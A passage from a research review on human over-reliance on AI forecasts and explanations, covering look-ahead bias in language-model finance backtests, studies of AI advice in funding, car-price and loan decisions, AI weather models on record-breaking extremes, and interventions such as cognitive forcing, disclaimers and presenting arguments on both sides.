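This takes more than 90 years with monthly forecasts of one market, and over four years with one forecast each trading day, by which time the model will be obsolete. An analyst can collect cases faster by forecasting many shares at once, but shares tend to rise and fall together, so a thousand forecasts made on the same day provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

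Researchers have tried several ways out. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* presents FINCAD, a method that tries to subtract the model's memory from its answer. A language model gives each possible next word a score and favours words with high scores. FINCAD first searches for an instruction that brings out as much of the model's memory of past outcomes as possible. It then subtracts the resulting scores from the scores the model gives after reading the news. In simplified form:

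adjusted score = score after reading the news − α × score from memory

The strength of the correction, α, varies with the company and the date. Suppose that after reading the news, the model scores "rise" two points above "fall", which gives "rise" a probability of 88%. If the model also scores "rise" two points higher from memory alone, an α of 0.5 reduces the lead to one point and the probability to 73%. An α of 1 removes the lead. Choosing α is difficult because what the model learned in training includes legitimate knowledge, such as how banks usually respond to higher interest rates, as well as outcomes it should not know.

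Another approach is to train models only on text up to a set date, so they never see what happened later. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this with a series of small language models. Financial signals with look-ahead bias had significantly more apparent predictive power than signals without it (t = 10.65). A t-statistic of about 2 is usually enough to call a result significant, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. But the statistic doesn't measure how much more money the biased signals would appear to make. The researchers suggest using their small models to measure the bias, and don't expect them to replace leading commercial models.

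*Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using these models, takes a more optimistic view than Lopez-Lira and colleagues. It argues that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. A researcher can draw conclusions from a model's average error on past cases if she has a guarantee that those cases did not leak into its training. A documented training cutoff can provide that guarantee for events after the cutoff, but she has no guarantee for earlier events if the developer keeps the training data secret.

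Some researchers accept having less data. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) tests labour-market predictions mainly on figures from after the cutoff, which it acknowledges could limit its statistical power. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy* (2026) evaluates nowcasts, which are estimates of the current state of the economy made before the official figures come out, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

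Because of look-ahead bias, an impressive backtest is weak evidence that a particular system can forecast future events. Some language models can, since the bots that nearly matched professional forecasters on Metaculus were answering questions about events that had not yet happened.

### How a sensible story hides the flaw

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Suppose an analyst asks a model trained on text up to October 2023 to assess the bank as if it were January 2023. The model replies that the bank is in danger because it holds many long-term bonds, which lose value as interest rates rise. It adds that most of the bank's deposits are above the government insurance limit, so customers might rush to withdraw them.

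All of this was true, and investors could have known it in January. An analyst who checks each statement against the bank's filings will find no information from after January, and will probably conclude that the model reached its forecast by reasoning. But the filings also contained many reassuring facts, and knowing that the bank failed makes it easy to pick out the facts that mattered. A faithful explanation would mention that the training text reported the failure, but the instruction to imagine that it is January tells the model to leave that out.

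Without the explanation, the analyst might have questioned why the forecast was so confident. A better check than reading the explanation is to compare the model's forecasts for other banks to which the same reasoning applies. Many banks that held long-term bonds and large deposits in January 2023 survived. If the forecasts for those banks are equally pessimistic, the model may be applying a general rule, but if only the forecasts for banks that failed are pessimistic, it is probably recalling the outcomes.

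This flaw differs from a mistyped blood pressure or a hospital ward missing from the data. The inputs to the next live forecast may be correct, but the track record people use to justify relying on the system is wrong.

### Choosing which projects to fund

The experiments closest to finance concern project funding, car prices and loans. None of them tested whether a language model's explanation changes the decisions that professional investors, analysts or loan officers make from a forecast based on faulty data, so the evidence for these professionals is indirect.

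The largest is a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage proposals, which were real entries to a 2024 health challenge run by MIT Solve, a funder of projects with a social purpose. The evaluators decided which proposals should go on to the next round. This is funding selection rather than market forecasting, although venture capital firms do a similar task when they screen pitches.

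*The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier draft, describes how GPT-4 judged each proposal on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the team had at least a prototype, and two were matters of judgement, such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. Evaluators worked with no AI, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, or with its recommendations and written reasons of around 200 words. Each person tried two of the three. They could always read the full proposal, with a timer set to two and a half minutes for each one.

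The table shows how often the evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's. Those who worked without AI never saw its recommendation, so their column shows how often evaluators would agree with GPT-4 anyway.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance the proposal | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject it on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject it on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
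| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The conference paper puts the overall effect of AI at 19%, which probably means percentage points, judging by the draft's figures. Most of this effect came from the recommendation itself. The written reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of judgement, where they raised agreement by another 12 points. An evaluator can check the proposal to see whether a prototype exists, but has to judge whether the proposal deserves a reviewer's time. Forecasts resemble these matters of judgement, because next year's default rate can't be looked up in a document.

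Greater agreement would be an improvement if GPT-4 was right. The newest version of the study compares the evaluators' decisions with an expert panel's. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that advice alone improved the evaluators' decisions, but advice with reasons did not. The reasons led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators also let through fewer weak proposals. The reasons therefore seem to have made evaluators stricter without making them better at telling strong proposals from weak ones.

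The versions differ on whether people given AI advice with reasons did better than people without AI. The 2025 conference paper reports that both AI groups outperformed people working without AI. The earlier draft reports better selections only for people given advice without reasons, as does Wright's account of the newest version. All of them report that adding reasons to the advice did not improve decisions.

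Wrongly rejecting a good project is an especially hard mistake to learn from, because a fund eventually sees a bad project it backed fail but may never find out that one it turned down was good. Similarly, a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Its repayment records therefore cover only the people it accepted, and a model trained on them lacks the same information.

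Wright describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, but in the draft only 72 were experts connected with MIT Solve. The others were 113 undergraduates on a business course and 43 people from a leadership programme for students and recent graduates. The experts responded to the AI's rejections in much the same way as the others, so expertise did not protect them. However, the panel's opinion was the standard for a right decision. Nobody yet knows which projects will succeed, so some of the rejections counted as wrong may turn out to be wise.

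The conference paper links agreement to how persuasive the reasons were and how well they fitted together across the five criteria. Coherence is a poor guide to whether the reasons are correct, because one model wrote them all about the same proposal and could easily repeat a misreading in each.

In the draft, evaluators who clicked around the page more were also more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it gave reasons for rejecting a proposal on factual grounds. The extra clicks may reflect careful reading that led them to disagree. But Lane and colleagues did not assign people to click more, so evaluators who already doubted the rejection may instead have clicked more to look for evidence against it.

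### Explanations and car prices

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested whether explanations make people abandon correct answers. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP attributions for the car's features. The attributions were scores rather than prose, so the experiment doesn't measure what fluent writing adds.

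The AI was originally 98% accurate. To produce mistakes that people had a chance of noticing, the researchers altered some of its input data until it was right about only half the cars. The experiment is unusual because the AI's errors came from bad inputs, but few people would keep using an AI that was wrong so often.

Participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one an average of 1.0 times out of 12, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times. Following the AI therefore lowered their scores by an average of about 0.4 correct answers. They received no feedback, so they could not learn how unreliable it was.

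The paper argues that explanations have two opposing effects. People who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches, other things being equal. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both of these beliefs went with more harmful switches. The researchers estimated the strength of each link, which allows a simple calculation:

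- through trust in the AI's competence: 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211
- through shifted responsibility: 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217
- directly: −0.255

The sum is +0.173, so on balance people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. But explanations made the AI seem only slightly more transparent (0.192). Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.033, a very weak link between explanations and harmful switches.

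The direct comparison also doesn't establish that explanations caused more harmful switching, although it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person. With 200 people, a correlation needs to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant.

Matschak and colleagues' account of why people switch is plausible but unproven. They randomly assigned the explanations, but they measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. Someone who had just followed the AI several times might rate it as competent to justify having done so. The finding about responsibility still deserves a better test in finance, where an analyst may expect less blame for losing money by following the firm's model than by overruling it.

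### Loan decisions and unwanted explanations

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. An AI forecast the risk of default. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised a borrower for being female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit.

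This is evidence that explanations don't simply make people compliant. People may not react as strongly to a data flaw, though, because an income figure with a missing digit looks like any other income figure, whereas a penalty for being female is objectionable as soon as someone reads it.

Explanations can also help a loan officer use information the AI may lack. Suppose the AI forecasts a 5% risk of default, and she has just learned by phone that the borrower lost his job. She can't tell from the number alone whether the forecast takes this into account. If the explanation reads "low risk because of a steady salary of $5,000 a month", she knows that the data are out of date and that the true risk is probably higher. If it instead mentions the borrower's unemployment and large savings, she has much less reason to change the forecast.

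People may not recognise this benefit. In a secondary experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. Participants failed to think through how they would act on the different information an explanation might contain. To see its value, the loan officer would have to realise, before opening the explanation, that a mention of a salary would change her decision.

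Pay can also discourage people from reading AI explanations. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the AI's forecasts but avoided the explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know about discrimination that might be profitable. The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. Bank staff who are rewarded for repayment could therefore read the risk score and skip the explanation, even when it would have told them that the salary was out of date.

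## Weather and climate: rare extremes and slow feedback

Weather and climate forecasts take very different lengths of time to check. A weather forecast covers the next few hours to about two weeks, and a forecaster can compare it with the actual weather within days. A seasonal outlook gives, for example, the chance that next winter will be wetter than usual, so its users see one outcome per season. A climate projection describes conditions decades ahead under assumed greenhouse gas emissions. A planner who uses one to set the height of a sea wall may retire before anyone can tell whether the wall is high enough.

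This delay affects how soon anyone could notice a persistent fault. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance of rain whenever the true chance is 60%. For the gap of 10 percentage points to equal two standard errors, a user needs about this many independent outcomes:

n = (2 × √(0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1)² ≈ 96

With one such forecast a day, this takes a little over three months. With one outlook each season, it takes 24 years.

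### How AI models learn from past weather

Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. Most AI weather models learn instead from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. ERA5 combines old observations with a physics-based model to estimate conditions everywhere on a grid, including places with no weather station. In each training step, an AI model predicts the atmosphere's state some hours after a given moment, and software adjusts the model to reduce its error. Training repeats this step over decades of reconstructed weather. Any bias in the reconstruction can pass into the forecasts.

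The equations of physics still apply when weather is more extreme than anything in the training data (an out-of-distribution case), but patterns learned from past weather might not. Sebastian Engelke, a statistician at the University of Geneva, says in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range" of their training data. However, a local record may resemble weather elsewhere in a global model's training data. This may be why the AI model GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well.

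### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, including Engelke, concluded in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models. The final version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), defines a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can produce many heat records.

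Most of the AI models beat HRES, a leading European physics-based model, over the full year. But HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Engelke concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026).

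These AI models give a single value for each place and time, and their training pushes that value towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has a 60% chance of reaching 36°C and a 40% chance of reaching 41°C, in a town where the record is 40°C. A model that learned these odds perfectly would forecast the average, 38°C. That looks like an ordinary hot day, and a language model given only this number would have no basis for mentioning a possible record.

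HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather. If its forecast were a random draw from the two outcomes, it would predict 41°C in 40% of such cases, correctly forecasting some records but also raising false alarms. A test limited to record-breaking days counts the correct forecasts but leaves out the false alarms.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both for 2022. One of the authors, Zhongwei Zhang, had led the earlier study. Their rates imply the following for every 100 heat records that occurred:

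| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for someone who considers a missed record more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. That might well be the view of a city that opens cooling centres, but perhaps not of a railway that cancels trains. Biegert and colleagues found that the models were about equally informative about extremes, apart from Pangu-Weather, which was less so. The models differed mainly in how readily they forecast a record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected each model's forecasts in the same way before comparing them, and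 found the AI models more informative in most settings.

Averaging explains why the AI models missed so many records, but not why HRES had smaller errors when records were broken. In the example, the average forecast is 3 degrees too low on a day that reaches 41°C. A random choice between the two outcomes is exactly right 40% of the time and 5 degrees too low otherwise. Its root mean square error, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, is 3.9 degrees. That is larger than the average forecast's error, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

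For temperature, the result may depend partly on the data used to check the forecasts. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, re-examined forecasts made two days ahead in 2020. On heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES did better when they were checked against the estimates of current weather from which it starts its forecasts. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either set of data, so the AI models' weakness there is better established.

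#### Newer models that forecast a range

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of dozens of possible forecasts. In the example, about 40% of them would show 41°C, so the risk of a record would stay visible. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the leading European physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI ensembles.

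A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. The AI ensembles' forecast probabilities of a record closely matched how often records were broken. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature rose above every physics-based forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles had given a substantial probability to temperatures near the true value.

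The AI ensembles' advantage was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, whose readings neither AI model had trained on directly. At these stations, 50–52% of records exceeded every AI forecast, while 62–63% exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, also on 2022. Two days ahead, they scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. On wind, three did better and one did worse. For heat far beyond the old record, the advantage grew to 55–62%, but only 28 such cases occurred, and much of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. On those 28 cases alone, one AI ensemble, Google's WeatherNext 2, scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

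The 2025 study's conclusion therefore no longer holds for heat records in general. It may still hold for some wind records and for the most extreme heat, where one year provides too few cases to tell.

Checking a forecast afterwards also depends on data that may be wrong. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the HRES starting estimates contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The same forecast of a record could therefore count as correct against one dataset and as a false alarm against the other.

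### What forecasters want to know

Professional forecasters rarely depend on a single model. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service (NWS) in 2021 and 2022 about new AI tools for predicting hail or storm type. Before the interviews, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information about a forecasting tool. At least half called each of seven kinds essential both for learning a tool and for using it. These included how accurate the tool had been, when it tended to fail, what its inputs were and how its output compared with observations. The seven did not include a ranking of the inputs that mattered most, which is what feature attributions provide.

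The forecasters also described learning to trust a tool by using it repeatedly. One said experienced forecasters build up a "catalog or library in their mind" of which model does better in which conditions. Another would not believe a model worked without trying it several times. Several said they had too little time during severe weather to study how a model works, and one preferred to use training before the storm season to learn how it produced its probabilities.

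Nine of the forecasters learned that the storm-type tool was being applied to output from a weather model it had not been trained on, a possible out-of-distribution problem. Only two said this made the tool less trustworthy. Three said it made no difference, and four said it made the tool more trustworthy, partly because the predicted storms appeared where they expected them. The interviews measured how much the forecasters trusted the tool but not how much they relied on it.

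In spring 2022, Flora, Gallo and colleagues ran an experiment that came closer to measuring decisions, reported in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*. Each day they randomly divided NWS forecasters and other participants into two groups. Both groups forecast the chances of tornadoes, large hail and damaging wind in one-hour periods that afternoon. Both had a detailed physics-based system, and one also had an AI tool that estimated how likely each storm was to cause damage.

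Participants could click on a storm to see five of its measurements and how they compared with those of past severe storms. The group with AI made better forecasts of all three hazards, but was not significantly more confident. Participants said the explanations helped them understand the tool but added to their workload. The same group received both the AI forecasts and the explanations, so the experiment did not isolate the explanations' effect on decisions. The explanations were also graphics, so the experiment did not test the effect of fluent prose.

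Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, tested the effect of showing people the data behind a forecast. Participants used an automated snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if more than six inches fell. The forecast was right either 70% or 90% of the time, and some participants also saw the raw data. The errors came from the unpredictability of snow in one experiment (208 people) and from faulty calculations in another (163 people), so in the second the raw data could reveal a mismatch.

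The raw data tended to help more when the forecast was less reliable, though Short describes this only as a trend. This suggests that the data behind a forecast may be most useful when something is wrong. Participants also relied on the more reliable forecast less than they should have.

Under-use may be a bigger problem than over-reliance for some professionals too. Harrison, Jirak and Marsh (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance*, describe obstacles that may have slowed adoption of AI tools at the NWS's Storm Prediction Center. Dislike of AI itself does not seem to be the main reason. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML*, interviewed 29 forecasters and told only some of them at the start that a new tool used AI. Knowing this did not worsen their opinions of the tool,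 and it made some of them more excited about it. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* similarly found few differences in how participants in a 2021 forecasting exercise judged AI and other tools.

### An AI-made map with invented towns

Weather services have begun to test language models for writing text, as the Met Office did with the Shipping Forecast. The best-documented public error from generative AI at a weather service, however, was in a map. In early January 2026, the NWS office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. Mellen (2026), in *‘Whata Bod’*, reported that AI had invented some of the place names on the map, including "Orangeotild", which had a 10% chance of high winds, and "Whata Bod", just to the south, which was forecast to miss the stronger gusts. According to Mellen, it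 was not the first mistake of this kind.

The NWS confirmed the office had used AI to make the base map for its forecast. A spokeswoman said staff had quickly corrected the map, but a post with the wrong version stayed up until the day *The Washington Post* asked about it, according to beSpacific's *‘Whata Bod’*. The agency said it did not commonly use AI in its public material but did not prohibit it.

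The reported errors were in the map's spelling and geography, not in the wind forecast. Anyone who knew the area could have noticed them in seconds, so a lack of time probably does not explain why the office published the map. Residents would have found a wrong wind speed much harder to spot, because they did not already know how hard the wind would blow on Saturday.

### Frequent outcomes and missing ones

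The argument's fourth premise, that people can rarely check a high-stakes forecast in time, is often true during a storm. But forecasters can check afterwards, and the experience helps them with the next storm. If a model regularly forecasts too much rain over one valley, a local forecaster will probably learn to correct for it, however convincing the explanation sounds. The premise is therefore weaker for recurring faults than for new ones, such as a sensor that failed that morning.

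Even daily feedback provides little experience of record-breaking weather. In a stable climate, after 39 years of data, the chance that next July will set a new July heat record at a given place is 1 in 40. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite research showing that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than in a stable climate. At four times the stable-climate rate, a given place would still set only one July record per decade. The forecasters whom Cains and colleagues interviewed had a median of 16 years' experience at the NWS, so a typical one who had stayed in the same place would have seen one or two such records. A forecaster can learn from thousands of ordinary days that a model is reliable and still know little about how it performs in record-breaking weather, when forecasts matter most.

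Planners and insurers usually have more time than forecasters before they must act. A planner can spend months checking whether a flood projection uses the right land heights or whether someone has moved the tide gauge. If checking means examining the data, the fourth premise therefore fits planners less well than it fits forecasters.

Planners are much worse off if checking means comparing the forecast with what happens. Suppose a report gives a property a 1% chance of flooding each year, but a mistake in the land heights hides a true chance of 2%. The chance of seeing no flood in 30 years is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, if the report is right and 0.98³⁰, or 55%, if it is wrong. Thirty years without a flood would therefore barely help the owner tell whether the report is right. An insurer with many properties could learn faster by comparing claims across them, although this helps less because properties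 often flood together.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether AI-written explanations make planners or insurers over-rely on climate projections. The electricity experiment with corrupted data used weekly forecasts and had no human readers. The weather studies looked at forecasters, who see outcomes within hours or days. Researchers have not yet tested whether planners use their extra time to check the data behind a well-written climate report or take the report as a reason not to.

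## Changing what the reader sees and does

A planner may have months to check a forecast and still not check it. Training may not be enough either, since ChatGPT's errors still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. Many researchers have therefore tried changing what people see on the screen when they make a decision, or what they must do before they can accept advice.

Such a measure can reduce over-reliance without improving decisions, because people may also reject more correct advice. A measure that improves decisions on average may still leave a data flaw hidden, because someone who thinks harder about a faulty number still needs something to compare it with.

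### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative first.

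Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely assess each explanation and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is. They showed 199 people in the United States photographs of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but identified the right ingredient to remove only 75% of the time.

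Some people worked without the AI, while others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the cognitive forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to remove.

| Design | Right on all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
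|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much better without its help. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

This experiment is unusually relevant to missing data because the AI made its mistakes by failing to recognise an ingredient, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have found the missing ingredient, much as a manager could find a missing ward by comparing the data with a list of wards. Few people who saw the suggestion immediately seem to have made this comparison. Forcing probably led more people to check the photograph again, but a manager who sees only the hospital's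 total admissions can't make a similar check.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose a design by asking its staff which one they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

The benefits were uneven too. Among people who enjoy mental effort more than average, forcing cut the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people who enjoy thinking less are more likely to over-rely on AI, but that group followed wrong advice less often, largely because they more often chose some other wrong ingredient.

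#### Why accuracy did not improve

People were right about 57% of meals with cognitive forcing and 56% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But forcing raised their accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong, which alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. The averages therefore imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the meals that the AI got right.

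If those two effects stayed the same while the AI's error rate, e, changed, the effect of forcing in percentage points would be:

change in accuracy = 19 × e − 5 × (1 − e)

Forcing people to think about every forecast could do more harm than good when the forecasts are usually right. Based on rough figures from one experiment about food, it would lower accuracy by about 4 points with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, but raise accuracy by 7 points if a data fault made the AI wrong half the time. The break-even error rate is about 21%.

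Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to help. They would identify those cases partly from the AI's uncertainty. But a model's confidence can stay high when its data is flawed, so a check on the data would be a better trigger for catching data flaws.

#### Newer tests

Later results are mixed. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried giving people only part of an explanation and leaving them to work out the rest. They asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). In both tasks, people could check the suggestion against the network or text in front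 of them, as they could in the maze experiments.

*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to counteract a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?* mentions research suggesting that forcing can even make automation bias worse. The findings may disagree because extra thought helps only when people can discover the error. People who cannot check a suggestion may spend the time finding reasons to accept it.

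### Recording an estimate first

Asking people for their own estimate before they see a forecast is a form of cognitive forcing. It should reduce anchoring, because the forecast is no longer the first number they consider. It also makes disagreements visible. A manager who has written down 100 patients and then sees a forecast of 80 has a reason to ask why the forecast is 20 lower.

Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research, including work on loan defaults, in which people made better decisions if they decided before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the dermatology experiments described earlier, the order had no clear effect on accuracy. A more recent trial gives some support to showing the recommendation first.

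Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. A customised version of GPT-4 suggested diagnoses and next steps. It could then compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out where the two differed and criticise both. Some doctors answered before seeing the AI's analysis and others after.

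The doctors who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. Those who started with the AI's analysis scored 85%. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the second group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

The AI scored 87% alone, so doctors usually gained by taking its advice. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial can't show whether answering first protects doctors from bad advice. Among the doctors who answered first, consulting the AI raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

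Answering before the AI took only slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI went first, and the difference could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the average for answering first rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. An extra minute and a half is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but perhaps not for each of 30 risk scores.

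#### The AI can copy the person

Doctors in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in a sample of 29 cases, the list from that analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not received a doctor's answers, its list included all three diagnoses a doctor had given for the same case only 3% of the time.

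This copying could make a safeguard falsely reassuring. Suppose a manager estimates 85 admissions and the system passes her estimate to the language model. The model might explain why 85 is reasonable, and she would take this as a second opinion even though it is partly her own. Designers can avoid this by keeping her estimate out of the model's prompt. Judging by this trial, instructing the model to ignore the estimate is not enough.

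An estimate made before seeing the forecast is also useful only if it draws on different information. A manager who has talked to the wards may write 100 even when the database shows 80. But if she bases her estimate on the same daily totals as the forecast, she will also write 80 after a week of missing data. Her agreement with the forecast would make both look more reliable than they are.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and hints

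Less demanding measures change the advice but not the task. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three of them in an experiment with 400 participants. Each participant answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and then answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers, and a jar estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true number.

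One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. A third saw highlighting on the words where the language model's output was uncertain. The last group received guidance that did not state the answer, so they had to work out the AI's recommendation.

These measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. The disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad on the LSAT questions but not on the jars. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinions of the advice. Leaving the answer unstated made people better at keeping their own answers when they should, in both tasks, but the advice took significantly longer to process. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more when they chose wrongly whether to follow the advice than when they chose correctly.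 Their sense of having been careful would therefore be a poor test of whether a measure had worked.

A disclaimer is easy to add, but it stays the same when a data feed fails. A general warning that AI can make mistakes therefore gives a hospital manager no reason to phone a particular ward on a particular morning. In Skitka's flight simulator, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference to errors.

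Highlighting varies from one explanation to the next, but it shows the model's uncertainty about which word to write next, which is the wrong kind for finding data flaws. A model that copies "80" from its prompt will have almost no uncertainty about that word, even if the true figure is 100. Highlighting might draw attention to an invented remark about flu but make the false total look more reliable by comparison.

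Withholding the answer could help more, depending on what people see instead. If the hospital's system showed the manager each ward's admissions and let her work out the forecast, she would probably notice a column of zeros. If it showed only the daily totals, she would still arrive at 80, but it would take her longer.

### Arguments for and against

Another approach keeps the written explanation but adds the case against the AI's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong. The researchers chose problems that most participants could not solve, so that people would have to depend on what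 came with the answer.

Five groups of 25 people saw different material. One group saw only the model's answer. Three others also saw either an argument for it, arguments for and against it, or the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering. The last group saw a summary of the trace.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

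false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
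| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest rate of false trust. They were 6.6 points more accurate than people who saw only the answer, but people who saw raw reasoning traces had exactly the same accuracy as those who saw both sides.

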